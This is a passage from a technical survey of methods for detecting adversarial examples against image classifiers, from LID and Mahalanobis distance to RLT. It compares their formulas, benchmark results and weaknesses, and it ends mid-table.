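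Ma and colleagues expect adversarial examples to have high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) because a perturbation can change every input value independently, while ordinary images vary in far fewer ways. An adversarial example therefore tends to leave the thin region that ordinary images occupy, and its neighbours come from several such regions. In their example, an ordinary and an adversarial point have the same number of nearby neighbours, the same mean distance to them (0.19) and the same estimated density (0.92), so these simpler measures don't separate them, but the LID estimate is 1.53 for the ordinary point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

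The full detector computes one LID value per layer. Ma and colleagues fit it as follows:

1. Take a batch of 100 ordinary images and attack each one. Also make a noisy copy of each, with random noise as large as the attack's perturbation.
2. At every layer, estimate the LID of all 300 images from their nearest neighbours among the ordinary images in the batch.
3. Repeat over many batches, then fit a logistic regression, a simple classifier that weighs the layers' values and outputs a probability. The adversarial images form one class, and the ordinary and noisy images form the other.

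The noisy copies are included so that the detector doesn't learn to flag harmless noise. The detector must be trained on adversarial examples, and in use it needs ordinary training images to compare with each new input.

In these 2018 tests on CIFAR-10, LID's AUC was 82.4% on one-step gradient examples and 98.9% on Carlini–Wagner examples. A detector that combined the local density of the activations with the model's uncertainty scored 70.4% and 93.8%. LID detected BIM examples more easily when the attack ran longer. Its AUC was 82.5% when BIM stopped as soon as the classifier erred, and 99.8% when BIM ran for a fixed 50 steps, which probably took the examples well past the class boundary. However, LID later did poorly on attacks with varied confidence margins.

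### The Mahalanobis detector

Straight-line distance treats all directions alike, but activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose one neuron's value for cat images typically varies by 2 around its mean and another's by 0.5. A deviation of 2 is unremarkable in the first neuron and extreme in the second. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring deviations in units of the usual spread, so these two contribute 1 and 16 to the squared distance. It also accounts for neurons that tend to vary together.

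Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean activations $\mu_c$ of each class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, that records how activations vary around those means. The score of an input with activations $f(x)$ is

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\big(f(x) - \mu_c\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(f(x) - \mu_c\big) ,$$

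which is the negative squared distance to the closest class. A low score is suspicious. The closest class need not be the one the classifier predicted, so at any single layer an adversarial example that lands in the middle of the wrong class looks normal.

The formula assumes that the activations for each class form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud, and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that such clouds lead to class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. This doesn't prove the converse, and they say only that a softmax classifier's activations "might" form such clouds. As a check, they classified images by the nearest class mean and matched the accuracy of the original classifier.

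The detector adds two refinements. Before scoring an input at a given layer, it shifts every input value slightly in the direction that brings the activations closer to the nearest class. This is the same kind of step as FGSM, used for the opposite purpose. The detector then adds up the scores from several layers, weighted by a logistic regression. Lee and colleagues found that the input shift separated ordinary and abnormal inputs better. They measured the effect of both refinements on house-number photographs fed to a CIFAR-10 classifier, which are unlike the classifier's training images but not adversarial. At a 5% false-positive rate, the plain distance at the last hidden layer caught 54.5% of them and the full detector caught 96.4%.

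For each layer, the defender needs to store only one mean per class and one covariance matrix. The defender can compute these from ordinary data alone, but Lee and colleagues used adversarial examples to set the layer weights and the size of the nudge.

The Mahalanobis detector had a higher AUC than LID in 23 of 24 comparisons, which covered two classifier designs, three datasets and four attacks. The largest gap on CIFAR-10 was on Carlini–Wagner examples against a ResNet classifier, where the Mahalanobis detector's AUC was 95.8% and LID's was 82.2%. The paper's introduction presents almost the same two numbers as detection rates at a 5% false-positive rate, but the results section and its table give them as AUCs. A high AUC is easier to achieve than an equally high detection rate at that false-positive rate.

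### Deep k-nearest neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel's method, usually called DkNN, uses the labels of the neighbours. It stores the activations of every training image at every layer. For a new input, it finds the 75 training images with the most similar activations at each layer and counts how many of them have a label other than $j$:

$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\text{layers } \lambda} \big| \{ i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j \} \big| ,$$

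where $\Omega_\lambda$ is the list of the neighbours' labels at layer $\lambda$. A large $\alpha$ means that the training data give the label $j$ little support.

To decide how large is too large, DkNN uses a calibration set of about 750 labelled images that the classifier did not train on. It computes $\alpha$ for each of these images with its true label and collects the results in a list $A$. For the new input, each candidate label gets the value

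$$p_j(x) = \frac{\big| \{ \alpha \in A : \alpha \ge \alpha(x, j) \} \big|}{|A|} ,$$

the share of calibration images with at least as much disagreement among their neighbours. DkNN predicts the label with the highest $p_j$, and that highest value is the prediction's credibility.

Suppose the network has four layers, which gives 300 neighbours in all. For "dog", 60 of the 300 disagree, and 30 of the 750 calibration images had at least 60 disagreeing neighbours, so $p_{\text{dog}}$ is 4%. For "cat", 240 disagree, and no calibration image had that many, so $p_{\text{cat}}$ is 0%. If the other labels also get 0%, DkNN predicts "dog" with a credibility of 4%. This low credibility is a reason to flag the image, even though no other label has any support.

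DkNN needs no adversarial examples, so it is an exception to Chen and colleagues' complaint that detectors of this family require a lot of attack data. But it needs large amounts of storage. For 60,000 training images, a layer with 20,000 activations requires storing 1.2 billion numbers. Papernot and McDaniel used an approximate search that compares the input only with a shortlist of likely neighbours, because the first layers of their networks had tens of thousands of activations.

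In their 2018 experiments, Papernot and McDaniel mostly measured how often DkNN recovered the correct label. It did so for 94.4% of Carlini–Wagner examples on handwritten digits, 80.5% on house numbers and 74.5% on traffic signs. The attack had a confidence margin of zero, so it stopped at the class boundary, where many neighbours still had the original label. DkNN recovered the correct label for only 14% to 18% of BIM examples. They suspect that BIM gives the image some real characteristics of the wrong class.

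They also report that most adversarial traffic signs had a credibility below 50%. This is weaker evidence of detection than it seems, because flagging every image below 50% could also flag up to half of ordinary images. The calibration only keeps the share of ordinary images flagged to at most about the threshold, so a threshold of 5% flags at most about 5% of them.

### Training images that influenced the answer

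*Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes, 2019) introduces the detector NNIF. It compares the training images closest to an input in the network's internal activations with the training images that most influenced the network's prediction for that input. The two groups should largely overlap for ordinary inputs, but not for adversarial examples.

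An influence function estimates how the loss on an input $z_{\text{test}}$ would change if a training image $z$ had counted slightly more during training:

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta)^{\top} H_\theta^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta) .$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $L$ is the loss, and $H_\theta$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves as the weights change. A negative value means the training image lowers the loss and so helps the network give its answer, while a positive value means it works against that answer.

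NNIF computes this value for every training image and picks the $M$ most helpful and the $M$ most harmful. For each of these, it finds the distance from the input in the last hidden layer and the rank among the input's nearest neighbours. The most helpful training image might be the third-nearest neighbour of an ordinary photograph, but the 12,000th-nearest neighbour of an adversarial example. A logistic regression trained on adversarial and ordinary images uses the $4M$ distances and ranks to classify the input as one or the other.

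*Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph* (Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists NNIF among the methods that use no adversarial examples, but NNIF trains its regression on them. Cohen and colleagues suggest a version that would depend on them much less. On DeepFool examples from CIFAR-10, the distances to the helpful images alone gave an AUC of 99.79%, against 99.82% for all the features, so a simple threshold on those distances might be enough. The ranks of the harmful images gave an AUC of only 66%. Harmful images belong to other classes whether or not the input is adversarial, so they always rank far from it.

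The defender must keep the whole training set and compare every new input with all of it. This was so slow that Cohen and colleagues used only 10,000 of the 49,000 training images when they tested the detector. They compared it with the three detectors above, after adding a logistic regression to DkNN so that it would also classify inputs as adversarial or not. The table shows some of the AUCs. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of 10.

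| Detector | DeepFool, CIFAR-10 | DeepFool, CIFAR-100 | Carlini–Wagner, CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DkNN | 95.8% | 76.7% | 96.9% | 93.8% |
| LID | 95.8% | 51.6% | 97.8% | 67.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 97.5% | 62.1% | 96.5% | 74.4% |
| NNIF | 99.3% | 77.2% | 99.5% | 96.5% |

All four detectors did well on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, LID was close to guessing on DeepFool examples, and even NNIF lost 22 points.

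### The latent neighbourhood graph

The detectors described so far compare the input with each neighbour separately. Abusnaina and colleagues also use the relations among the neighbours, which they represent as a graph (a set of points joined by links). Their latent neighbourhood graph (LNG) uses only the activations of the last hidden layer.

The defender builds a reference set from ordinary images and an adversarial version of each, made with one chosen attack. For a new input, the detector finds the five nearest points in the reference set, then the five nearest points to each of those, and selects the graph's points from this pool. Including neighbours of neighbours lets the graph follow a curved region of data that straight-line distance would cut across.

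Every point gets a link to the input. The strength of the link between two neighbours $i$ and $j$ depends on the distance $d(i,j)$ between them:

$$A_{i,j} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-t \cdot d(i,j) + \theta\big)} .$$

Training sets $t$ and $\theta$. For example, with $t = -1$ and $\theta = -3$, the link between two points has strength 0.88 at distance 1 and 0.12 at distance 5. A graph attention network then passes information between linked points and classifies the whole graph as ordinary or adversarial.

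LNG depends on adversarial examples both in its reference set and in training. The reference set started from 5,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 40,000 for ImageNet. In a 2021 test with a simpler graph that had no learned links, the AUC on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10 rose from 96.4% with two neighbours per point to 99.5% with five, and fell slightly with six. Abusnaina and colleagues report that the full method outperformed DkNN, LID and two other detectors across three datasets and six attacks. In 2026 Vashagh and Razavi-Far used graphs to transfer a detector from one network to another.

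### ML-LOO

Chen and colleagues also place ML-LOO in this family, but it doesn't measure distances to known data. Its scores come from feature attribution, a way of estimating how much each part of an input contributed to the classifier's answer. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, use the simplest kind, leave-one-out. They set one input value to zero, run the classifier again, and record how much the probability of the predicted class $c$ falls:

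$$\phi(x)_i = f(x)_c - f(x_{(i)})_c ,$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the image with value $i$ set to zero. If the classifier gives "dog" 90% on the full image and 88% without value $i$, the attribution of that value is 0.02.

Yang and colleagues noticed that these attributions are more spread out on adversarial examples. They measure the spread with the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. For example, if those percentiles are 0.00 and 0.02 for an ordinary image and −0.05 and 0.15 for its adversarial version, the range grows from 0.02 to 0.20. Yang and colleagues conjecture that attacks push images into regions where the classifier's output is unstable, so removing almost any pixel affects it.

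The simple version sets a threshold on this range and needs attack data only to choose the threshold. It fails when the attacker raises the wrong class's score far above the others. The full version therefore computes the same range for individual neurons in the middle layers, where Yang and colleagues expect signs of uncertainty to remain, and combines the results with a logistic regression. They trained it on 1,000 adversarial images and the 1,000 originals. It stores only the regression's weights, not training images or activations, but it must run the classifier once for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

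On Carlini–Wagner examples against a CIFAR-10 ResNet, the full version of ML-LOO caught 86% at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 57% for the Mahalanobis detector and 55% for LID. ML-LOO measures how the model responds to small changes in the input, so it is model-based by this report's definition, and its success is weak evidence about distance detectors.

### Why the distances are unreliable

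In a space with many dimensions, random points lie at nearly the same distance from one another. A squared distance is a sum with one term per dimension, and the sum varies less relative to its size as the number of terms grows. For points whose coordinates are random numbers between 0 and 1, distances typically vary by about 19% around their average in 10 dimensions, but by only 0.6% in 10,000. The effect is weaker for activations, because they are not random and vary in far fewer ways than a layer has neurons, but tiny differences in distance can still determine which training images count as neighbours.

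LID is especially sensitive to this because it depends on ratios of nearly equal distances. Distances of 3.8, 3.9, 3.95 and 4 give an estimate of about 45. Reducing the nearest distance to 3.7, a change of less than 3%, lowers the estimate by almost a quarter, to about 35. Real detectors use 20 or 30 neighbours, which steadies the estimate somewhat. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator isn't stable on batches of 100 images, but argue that the trained classifier compensates. They found that batches of 1,000 improved detection.

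Small batches also cause a problem that grows with the number of classes. A random batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images has about 10 from each class, so even an ordinary image will usually have at least half of its 20 neighbours in other classes. On CIFAR-100, the batch has about one image per class, so nearly all the neighbours are from other classes. This probably contributed to LID's near-random result in Cohen and colleagues' tests, which also used batches of 100 images.

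The Mahalanobis detector has a different difficulty, because its covariance matrix has one entry for every pair of activations. A layer with 64 channels of 32 × 32 values has 65,536 activations, so its matrix would have 4.3 billion entries, far too many to estimate from 50,000 training images. Lee and colleagues therefore average each channel to a single value, which leaves 64 numbers per image and a matrix of 4,096 entries. Averaging discards each activation's location in the image, so a change that raises a channel in one place and lowers it in another can cancel out in the average.

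The choice of layer matters as much as the choice of distance. An adversarial image of a cat still lies among the cats near the input, where a small perturbation has barely changed the activations, but a successful attack may have moved it among the dogs near the output. Adversarial images are easiest to detect somewhere in between, at a depth that depends on the network and the attack. Ma and colleagues found that on their CIFAR-10 network, LID began to separate adversarial from ordinary images only at the 19th of 26 layers (counting the input as the first) and did so best at the last. Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers of a DenseNet often worked better than the final one, including on DeepFool examples.

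Using every layer does not always improve detection. DkNN is based on the idea that neighbours should agree at all layers, but it performed very poorly when Cohen and colleagues applied it to all layers of a 34-layer ResNet, and they reported results for the last hidden layer only. For LID, the Mahalanobis detector and NNIF, using all layers sometimes raised the AUC on the attack they had trained on, but it weakened their results on unseen attacks. A logistic regression can give useless layers a weight near zero, as Lee and colleagues note, but it learns which layers are useless from one set of attacks on one network.

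These problems help explain why the same detector gets such different results from one paper to the next. All the AUCs below are for CIFAR-10, with one-step gradient attacks and Carlini–Wagner attacks:

| Tested by | Classifier | LID, one-step | LID, Carlini–Wagner | Mahalanobis, one-step | Mahalanobis, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 12-layer convolutional network | 82.4% | 98.9% | not tested | not tested |
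| Lee and colleagues | ResNet, 34 layers | 99.7% | 82.2% | 99.9% | 95.8% |
| Cohen and colleagues | ResNet, 34 layers | 98.2% | 97.8% | 99.8% | 96.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | ResNet, 20 layers | 97.2% | 99.0% | 77.0% | 96.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | DenseNet, 121 layers | 70.6% | 95.8% | 82.9% | 96.6% |

Ma and colleagues found that one-step attacks were much harder to detect with LID than Carlini–Wagner attacks, while Lee and colleagues found the reverse. Both the classifiers and the attack settings differed, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the distances themselves from the effects of these differences. The results do show that a single paper's AUC is a poor guide to how well a distance detector will work on another network.

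A detector with a high AUC can still be useless at a low false-positive rate. On CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues measured an AUC of 94.5% for the Mahalanobis detector on Carlini–Wagner examples against a ResNet. The detector caught 52% of these examples at a false-positive rate of 5% and none at 1%.

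## Detectors that test how the model behaves

Most model-based detectors disturb the network or the input, or take a derivative, and score the response, whereas distance detectors use an input's activations as they are. Many model-based detectors rely on an assumption about where adversarial examples lie relative to the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the classifier's answer changes. If an attack stops as soon as it succeeds, its example lies just past the boundary, so a small disturbance should change the answer back. The same disturbance may not change the answer for an example made with a large confidence margin, because that example lies deep inside the wrong class.

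### Changing the network's weights

Programmers sometimes plant small faults in a program to see whether their tests catch them. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, plant small faults in a neural network and count how often its answer for one input changes. They make a faulty copy, or mutant, in one of four ways: replacing a few weights with random numbers of similar size, shuffling the weights of a few neurons, swapping the weights of neurons in the same layer, or multiplying a few neurons' weights by −1. They keep only mutants whose test accuracy is at least 90% of the original's. The score is the label change rate,

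$$\varsigma(x) = \frac{|\{f_i \in F : f_i(x) \neq f(x)\}|}{|F|} ,$$

the share of mutants in the set $F$ that disagree with the original network $f$. The table gives average rates for 500 sign-flipped mutants. JSMA is an attack that pushes a few well-chosen pixels to their maximum.

| Inputs | MNIST, 5% of neurons changed | CIFAR-10, 0.5% of neurons changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, classified correctly | 3.9% | 5.1% |
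| Ordinary, misclassified | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| FGSM | 54.5% | 27.9% |
| JSMA | 59.1% | 47.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| DeepFool | 50.3% | 47.7% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to attacks changing an image as little as possible, which leaves most adversarial examples near the decision boundary, where each mutant's boundary lies in a slightly different place. A large pixel budget alone did not hide the examples, since more than half the mutants still disagreed when FGSM attacked digits with a budget of 0.35. But the Carlini–Wagner attack had no confidence margin, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to examples deep inside the wrong class.

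Running 500 mutants on every input would be slow, so the detector stops once the evidence is strong enough. It compares a flip rate slightly above a threshold ($p_0$) with one slightly below it ($p_1$). After $n$ mutants and $z$ flips, it computes

$$R = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{z} \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-z} .$$

The detector labels an input adversarial when this ratio falls to 1/19 and ordinary when it rises to 19. On CIFAR-10 the threshold was about 6%, which makes $p_0$ about 6.6% and $p_1$ about 5.4%. Each flip multiplies the ratio by 0.82, and each agreement multiplies it by 1.013. The detector needs about 50 mutants to classify an input whose label flips on a third of them, and about 230 to classify one whose label never flips.

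The detector's main weakness is that it flags many ordinary images. This happens because Wang and colleagues set the threshold just above the average flip rate of ordinary images, and many of them exceed it. With sign flips, the detector caught 90.6% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 but also flagged 26% of ordinary images. On MNIST it caught 96.4% and flagged 10.3%. A higher threshold flags fewer ordinary images but also catches fewer adversarial examples.

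Wang and colleagues count ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong as adversarial, so these false-positive rates leave them out. This definition suits an operator who wants to catch every mistake, but not one who wants to identify attackers.

Changing the model's weights doesn't always detect adversarial examples better than changing the input. Against FGSM on CIFAR-10, sign-flipped mutants had a lower AUC (89.6%) than an older method that adds random noise to the input and counts label changes (91.0%). Against Carlini–Wagner examples, the mutants did better, with 92.6% compared with 83.9%.

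### Which neurons activate which

NIC learns from ordinary images which activation values are normal in each layer and which neurons in one layer normally activate which neurons in the next. Suppose that on ordinary images, neuron A in one layer always activates with neuron B in the next, and neuron C with neuron D. An input that activates A and then D can pass the check on values, but the check on combinations, called the provenance check, is designed to catch it. NIC is slow because it has to process every neuron in the network.

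Chen and colleagues reimplemented NIC and tested it on six classifiers. It caught 73% to 98% of adversarial examples, depending on the classifier and the attack, and flagged 1% to 9% of ordinary images. The original may perform better than this version, which was written by competitors.

*NeuroTrace* uses graphs for the same purpose. Each point is a neuron, or a channel of a convolutional layer, whose activation exceeds a threshold, and each link carries the learned weight between two points. A graph neural network then classifies the whole graph as ordinary or adversarial. Unlike NIC, it has to train on adversarial examples. When it trained and tested on the same attack, its accuracy and AUC on CIFAR-10 were above 96% for all six attacks.

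Those tests used budgets up to 0.3, so large perturbations don't defeat this detector when it has trained on them. The result is much weaker evidence about small perturbations, which may affect the graph less.

### Attacking the input again

An input near the decision boundary should also be easy to attack. In *Attack as Detection* (2024), Zhao, Chen and colleagues therefore attack every incoming input and treat an easy attack as a sign that someone has already attacked the input. They argue that training moves ordinary images away from the boundary, because it keeps lowering the network's loss on images like them. Adversarial examples don't go through this process, and most attacks stop just past the boundary.

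The detector estimates an input's distance to the decision boundary from how long an attack such as JSMA runs on it, or how many iterations the attack needs. Measuring the distance directly is slow. *Attack as Defense* (2021), the earlier version of this work, reports that CLEVER, a published robustness score, took about 1,150 seconds for a single CIFAR-10 image. Adversarial examples from different attacks took a similar amount of time or number of iterations to attack, which suggests the detector may also work on unseen attacks.

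Some abnormal inputs are hard to attack, however. Zhao and colleagues found that backdoored images, which carry a pattern that an attacker has trained the network to respond to, are often harder to attack than ordinary ones. An adversarial example deep inside the wrong class's region would presumably be hard to attack too, so a detector that flags only easily attacked inputs would miss it. To handle attackers who know about the detector, Zhao and colleagues therefore add a second one aimed at large distortions, which uses an autoencoder, as MagNet does.

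### A noise test combined with a distance test

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) make almost the same measurement in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* but interpret it the opposite way, flagging an input when attacking it takes unusually many steps.

Their argument starts from two facts about ordinary photographs. Random noise rarely changes the classifier's answer, yet a gradient attack changes it in a few steps. Both can be true because a photograph has so many dimensions. Suppose a photograph has 150,528 values (224 × 224 pixels in three colours) and the nearest boundary is flat and 0.5 away in L2. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value moves the photograph about 39 in total, but typically only about 0.1 towards or away from the boundary. The noise pushes the photograph across the boundary less than once in a million tries, while a gradient attack moves it straight towards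 the boundary.

If an adversarial example is 0.05 past the same boundary, however, the noise carries it back across about 31% of the time. An example 2 past the boundary is 20 standard deviations away, so the noise almost never carries it back, but a gradient attack has to move it four times as far to cross the boundary as it would have to move the ordinary photograph.

The noise test computes

$$\Delta = \| h(x) - h(x + \eta) \|_1 ,$$

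where $h$ gives the class probabilities and $\eta$ is random noise. The distance test runs PGD on the input and counts the steps until the label changes, once toward a chosen class and once toward any other class. The detector flags the input if any of these three numbers exceeds its threshold.

The two tests together are meant to catch both small and large perturbations. An adversarial example that barely crosses into the wrong class fails the noise test. To make it resistant to noise, the attacker has to push it deeper into that class, where it fails the distance test. Yu and colleagues ran such an attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. After about 100 gradient steps, the noise scores of the altered images began to overlap with those of ordinary images, and at almost the same point the distance test began to separate the two groups. In this argument, a larger pixel budget matters because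 it lets the attacker push the example further past the boundary.

Against attackers who did not know about it, the combination caught 97.6% of PGD examples and 98.1% of Carlini–Wagner examples on ImageNet, at a false-positive rate of 5% and an L-infinity budget of 0.03. With a budget of 0.1, where the distortion is often visible, the rates fell to 89.6% and 57.0%.

The drop was probably bigger for Carlini–Wagner examples because that attack maximises the wrong class's lead and so pushes them deepest into that class's region. The distance test should catch these examples, but the number of steps needed varies so much among ordinary photographs that the threshold has to be high to avoid false alarms.

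Yu and colleagues also warn that neither of their assumptions holds on CIFAR-10. Their CIFAR-10 classifier tolerated only a tenth as much noise as their ImageNet one, and small images lie comparatively far from the decision boundary. They recommend the detector only where both assumptions hold. This may reconcile their interpretation of how much effort an attack takes with that of Zhao and colleagues, whose tests include CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

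### AdvCheck

AdvCheck, by Chen and colleagues, neither adds noise nor runs an attack on the input. It computes what they call the local gradient,

$$\mu(x) = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial \varphi(x)} ,$$

where $\varphi(x)$ is the list of activations in one layer and $y^c$ is the score of the predicted class $c$. This gives one number per activation: how fast the score would change if that activation rose slightly. By default they use the layer between the convolutional part of the network and the final fully connected part. They observed that these numbers can be up to a thousand times larger on adversarial examples than on ordinary images.

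A small fully connected network learns to tell the two kinds of gradient apart. Chen and colleagues train it on only 10 or 15 ordinary images and 200 or 300 noisy ones, which they make by adding random noise to ordinary images until the classifier gets them wrong, so AdvCheck needs no attack data. Training on FGSM examples instead or choosing a different layer made little difference, and the detection rate stayed above 95% in both experiments.

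The table shows the results for eight attacks, with 2,000 adversarial examples per attack, next to those for Chen and colleagues' copy of NIC. Each range runs from the worst result across the attacks to the best.

| Classifier | AdvCheck, detection rate | AdvCheck, false positives | NIC, detection rate | NIC, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 98.2–100% | 0% | 89.1–98.3% | 1.1% |
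| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.0–100% | 0.5% | 88.4–94.6% | 2.4% |
| LeNet-5, traffic signs | 95.6–99.7% | 0.7% | 87.4–96.0% | 6.2% |
| ResNet20, traffic signs | 95.8–100% | 0.6% | 72.6–93.8% | 7.2% |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 97.4–99.2% | 0.4% | 93.6–96.8% | 9.4% |
| MobileNetV1, ImageNet | 92.9–99.5% | 5.0% | 89.9–95.4% | 9.4% |

AdvCheck also flagged up to 97% of images that the classifier got wrong without any attack, such as photographs altered to imitate bad weather.

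These are excellent numbers, but it isn't clear what AdvCheck measures. Chen and colleagues define $y^c$ as the score before the softmax. In the standard MobileNet design, a single linear layer turns the pooled activations into class scores, so $y^c = w_c \cdot \varphi + b_c$ and the gradient is simply the list of weights $w_c$. That list is the same for every image the network labels "dog", altered or not, and a detector could not separate the images with it. Since AdvCheck caught at least 92.9% of the examples on MobileNet, the software probably differentiated the softmax probability $p_c$ instead. With only two classes, $c$ and $o$, that gradient is

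$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial \varphi} = p_c (1 - p_c)(w_c - w_o) .$$

The factor $p_c(1 - p_c)$ is 0.24 when the network is 60% confident and about 0.0001, or 2,400 times smaller, when it is 99.99% confident. That would explain the thousandfold gap that Chen and colleagues observed, and it would mean that AdvCheck largely detects low confidence. The training data would also contribute to this. Chen and colleagues limit the noise to an L2 length of 0.25, which on a CIFAR-10 image averages about one brightness step out of 255 per value. If that limit is meant literally, the noise could fool the classifier only on images that were already next to a decision boundary.

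If this reading is right, a confident adversarial example would have as small a gradient as an ordinary photograph, and the detector would miss it. Chen and colleagues' tests can't rule this out, because they don't include a Carlini–Wagner attack or vary the confidence margin.

The high detection rates on PGD, with a listed budget of 0.3, count against this reading, since a long PGD run at that budget usually makes the classifier very confident. But the perturbations may have been much smaller than the listed budgets. The settings give FGSM, a one-step attack, up to 1,000 iterations, which suggests the software searched for the smallest budget that worked. The results tables report neither the actual size of the perturbations nor the classifier's confidence. The attack listed as AutoAttack combines FGSM, PGD and a universal perturbation (one fixed pattern that fools the classifier on many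 images), and so differs from the standard suite.

Chen and colleagues did test a detector-aware attacker, who minimises

$$\text{MSE}\big(\mu(x), \mu(x')\big) - \lambda \, \ell(x', y) .$$

The first term is the mean squared difference between the local gradients of the original image $x$ and the altered image $x'$, and $\ell$ is the classifier's loss on the true label $y$. A small $\lambda$ gives more weight to matching the original's gradient. On MobileNet, AdvCheck detected 94.4% of these examples at $\lambda = 2$, 93.2% at 1.5, 84.2% at 1 and 81.6% at 0.8. On a traffic-sign classifier, it detected between 90.9% and 96.4%.

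Chen and colleagues conclude that AdvCheck withstands such attacks, but this test is weak evidence for that. Detection on MobileNet fell each time the attacker put more weight on evasion, and the test stopped at a weight of 0.8. Each attack also ran for only 10 iterations. Chen and colleagues chose 10 because the share of images that fooled the classifier had levelled off, but the evasion term may still have been improving.

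### BEYOND

BEYOND, which He and colleagues published in 2024, tests the responses of a self-supervised encoder, a network separate from the one under attack. Such encoders learn from unlabelled images, and are often trained to produce similar activations for differently altered copies of the same picture, such as a crop and a mirror image. As Yun and colleagues describe it, BEYOND makes altered copies of the input, passes them through the encoder and measures how stable the activations are. Cropping or flipping an adversarial example should change the activations more than doing the same to an ordinary photograph of a cat, whose activations should stay roughly the same.

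BEYOND is not trained on adversarial examples, so it cannot overfit to a particular attack. It mainly needs a good encoder for the kind of images being classified, and that encoder is usually far larger than the classifier it protects. Such encoders are easy to find for everyday photographs, but may not exist for more specialised images.

### RLT

Yun and colleagues set out to get similar results from the attacked network alone. They first measured how a change to the input grows as it passes through the layers. Let $z_k(x)$ be the activations of layer $k$, a list of $D_k$ numbers, and $x'$ an altered copy of $x$. The size of the change at layer $k$, and its growth from that layer to the next, are

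$$d_k = \frac{\| z_k(x') - z_k(x) \|_2^2}{D_k} , \qquad A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k} ,$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the change measures 0.010, 0.012, 0.013 and 0.200 at four successive layers, the growth is 1.2, 1.1 and 15.4, so nearly all of it happens in the last transition.

Yun and colleagues used random crops, mirror images and random noise to define a normal range for each transition, with an upper limit three standard deviations above the average. Across four classifier designs and three datasets, at least one transition exceeded its limit for 87.51% of attacked inputs and 3.57% of harmlessly altered ones. In attacked inputs, the largest transition accounted for an average of 70% of the total growth. The researchers call this pattern "a few large shifts".

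The 3.57% is less impressive than it looks, because the limits came from the same three alterations that Yun and colleagues then tested. Cropping or flipping an image also changes its pixels far more than most attacks do, which probably leaves less room for the change to grow as it passes through the model.

The 87.51% figure varies by attack, from almost 100% for PGD to 76% for Carlini–Wagner. The location of the largest shift also varies by network and dataset. In the ResNets, it was most often at the step from the last hidden layer to the class scores on CIFAR-10, and in a late convolutional stage on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In the VGG networks on ImageNet, it was in the first stage.

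A detector can't compute these growth rates because it doesn't have the original image. RLT therefore uses two substitute scores, which Yun and colleagues fit only on ordinary images.

Recovery testing (RT) trains small networks to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. If an attack turns a cat into a "dog" partway through the network, the recovery networks, which have seen only ordinary images, should reconstruct a dog's earlier activations where the real ones still resemble a cat's. With $m$ recovered layers and squared errors $e = (e_1, \dots, e_m)$, the score is

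$$\text{RT}(x) = \big( \log m - H(\sigma(e)) \big) \cdot \log\Big( \frac{1}{m} \sum_k e_k \Big) ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the softmax and $H$ is the entropy, which is highest when the errors are equal. Four errors of 1 give a score of 0. Errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 give 1.12 × 0.69 = 0.78, because the error is both larger and concentrated in one layer.

Logit-layer testing (LT) covers the last step, from the final hidden layer to the class scores, which RT can't reconstruct. It applies a few learned transformations to the image and compares the change in the output, $\Delta \ell_g$, with the change in the activations, $\Delta z_g$:

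$$\text{LT}(x) = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{g=1}^{G} \log \frac{H(p(x)) \, \Delta \ell_g}{\Delta z_g} ,$$

again leaving out small constants. Here $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities and $G$ is the number of transformations, at most six. Yun and colleagues train the transformations to disturb the activations of ordinary images as much as possible while leaving the answer unchanged. If a transformed copy of an ordinary image still gets 98% for the predicted class and a copy of an adversarial example gets only 55%, then with two classes $\Delta \ell_g$ is 0.0008 for the first and 0.405 for the second.

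To combine the two scores, RLT converts each one to its percentile among ordinary images, converts that percentile to the matching value on a standard normal distribution, and adds the squares of the two values. An input at the 97.5th percentile on RT and the 50th on LT has a combined score of 1.96² + 0² = 3.84. An input at the 97.5th percentile on both has a combined score of 7.68. If the two scores were independent, 5% of ordinary images would exceed 5.99, so only the second input would be flagged at a 5% false-positive rate. In practice, the threshold is estimated from real images.

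The AUCs show how the scores complement each other, with BEYOND for comparison:

| Score | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, Square | ImageNet, FGSM | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT | 99.9% | 99.99% | 85.4% | 94.3% | 99.99% | 92.2% |
| LT | 97.5% | 99.6% | 97.5% | 96.2% | 97.9% | 94.1% |
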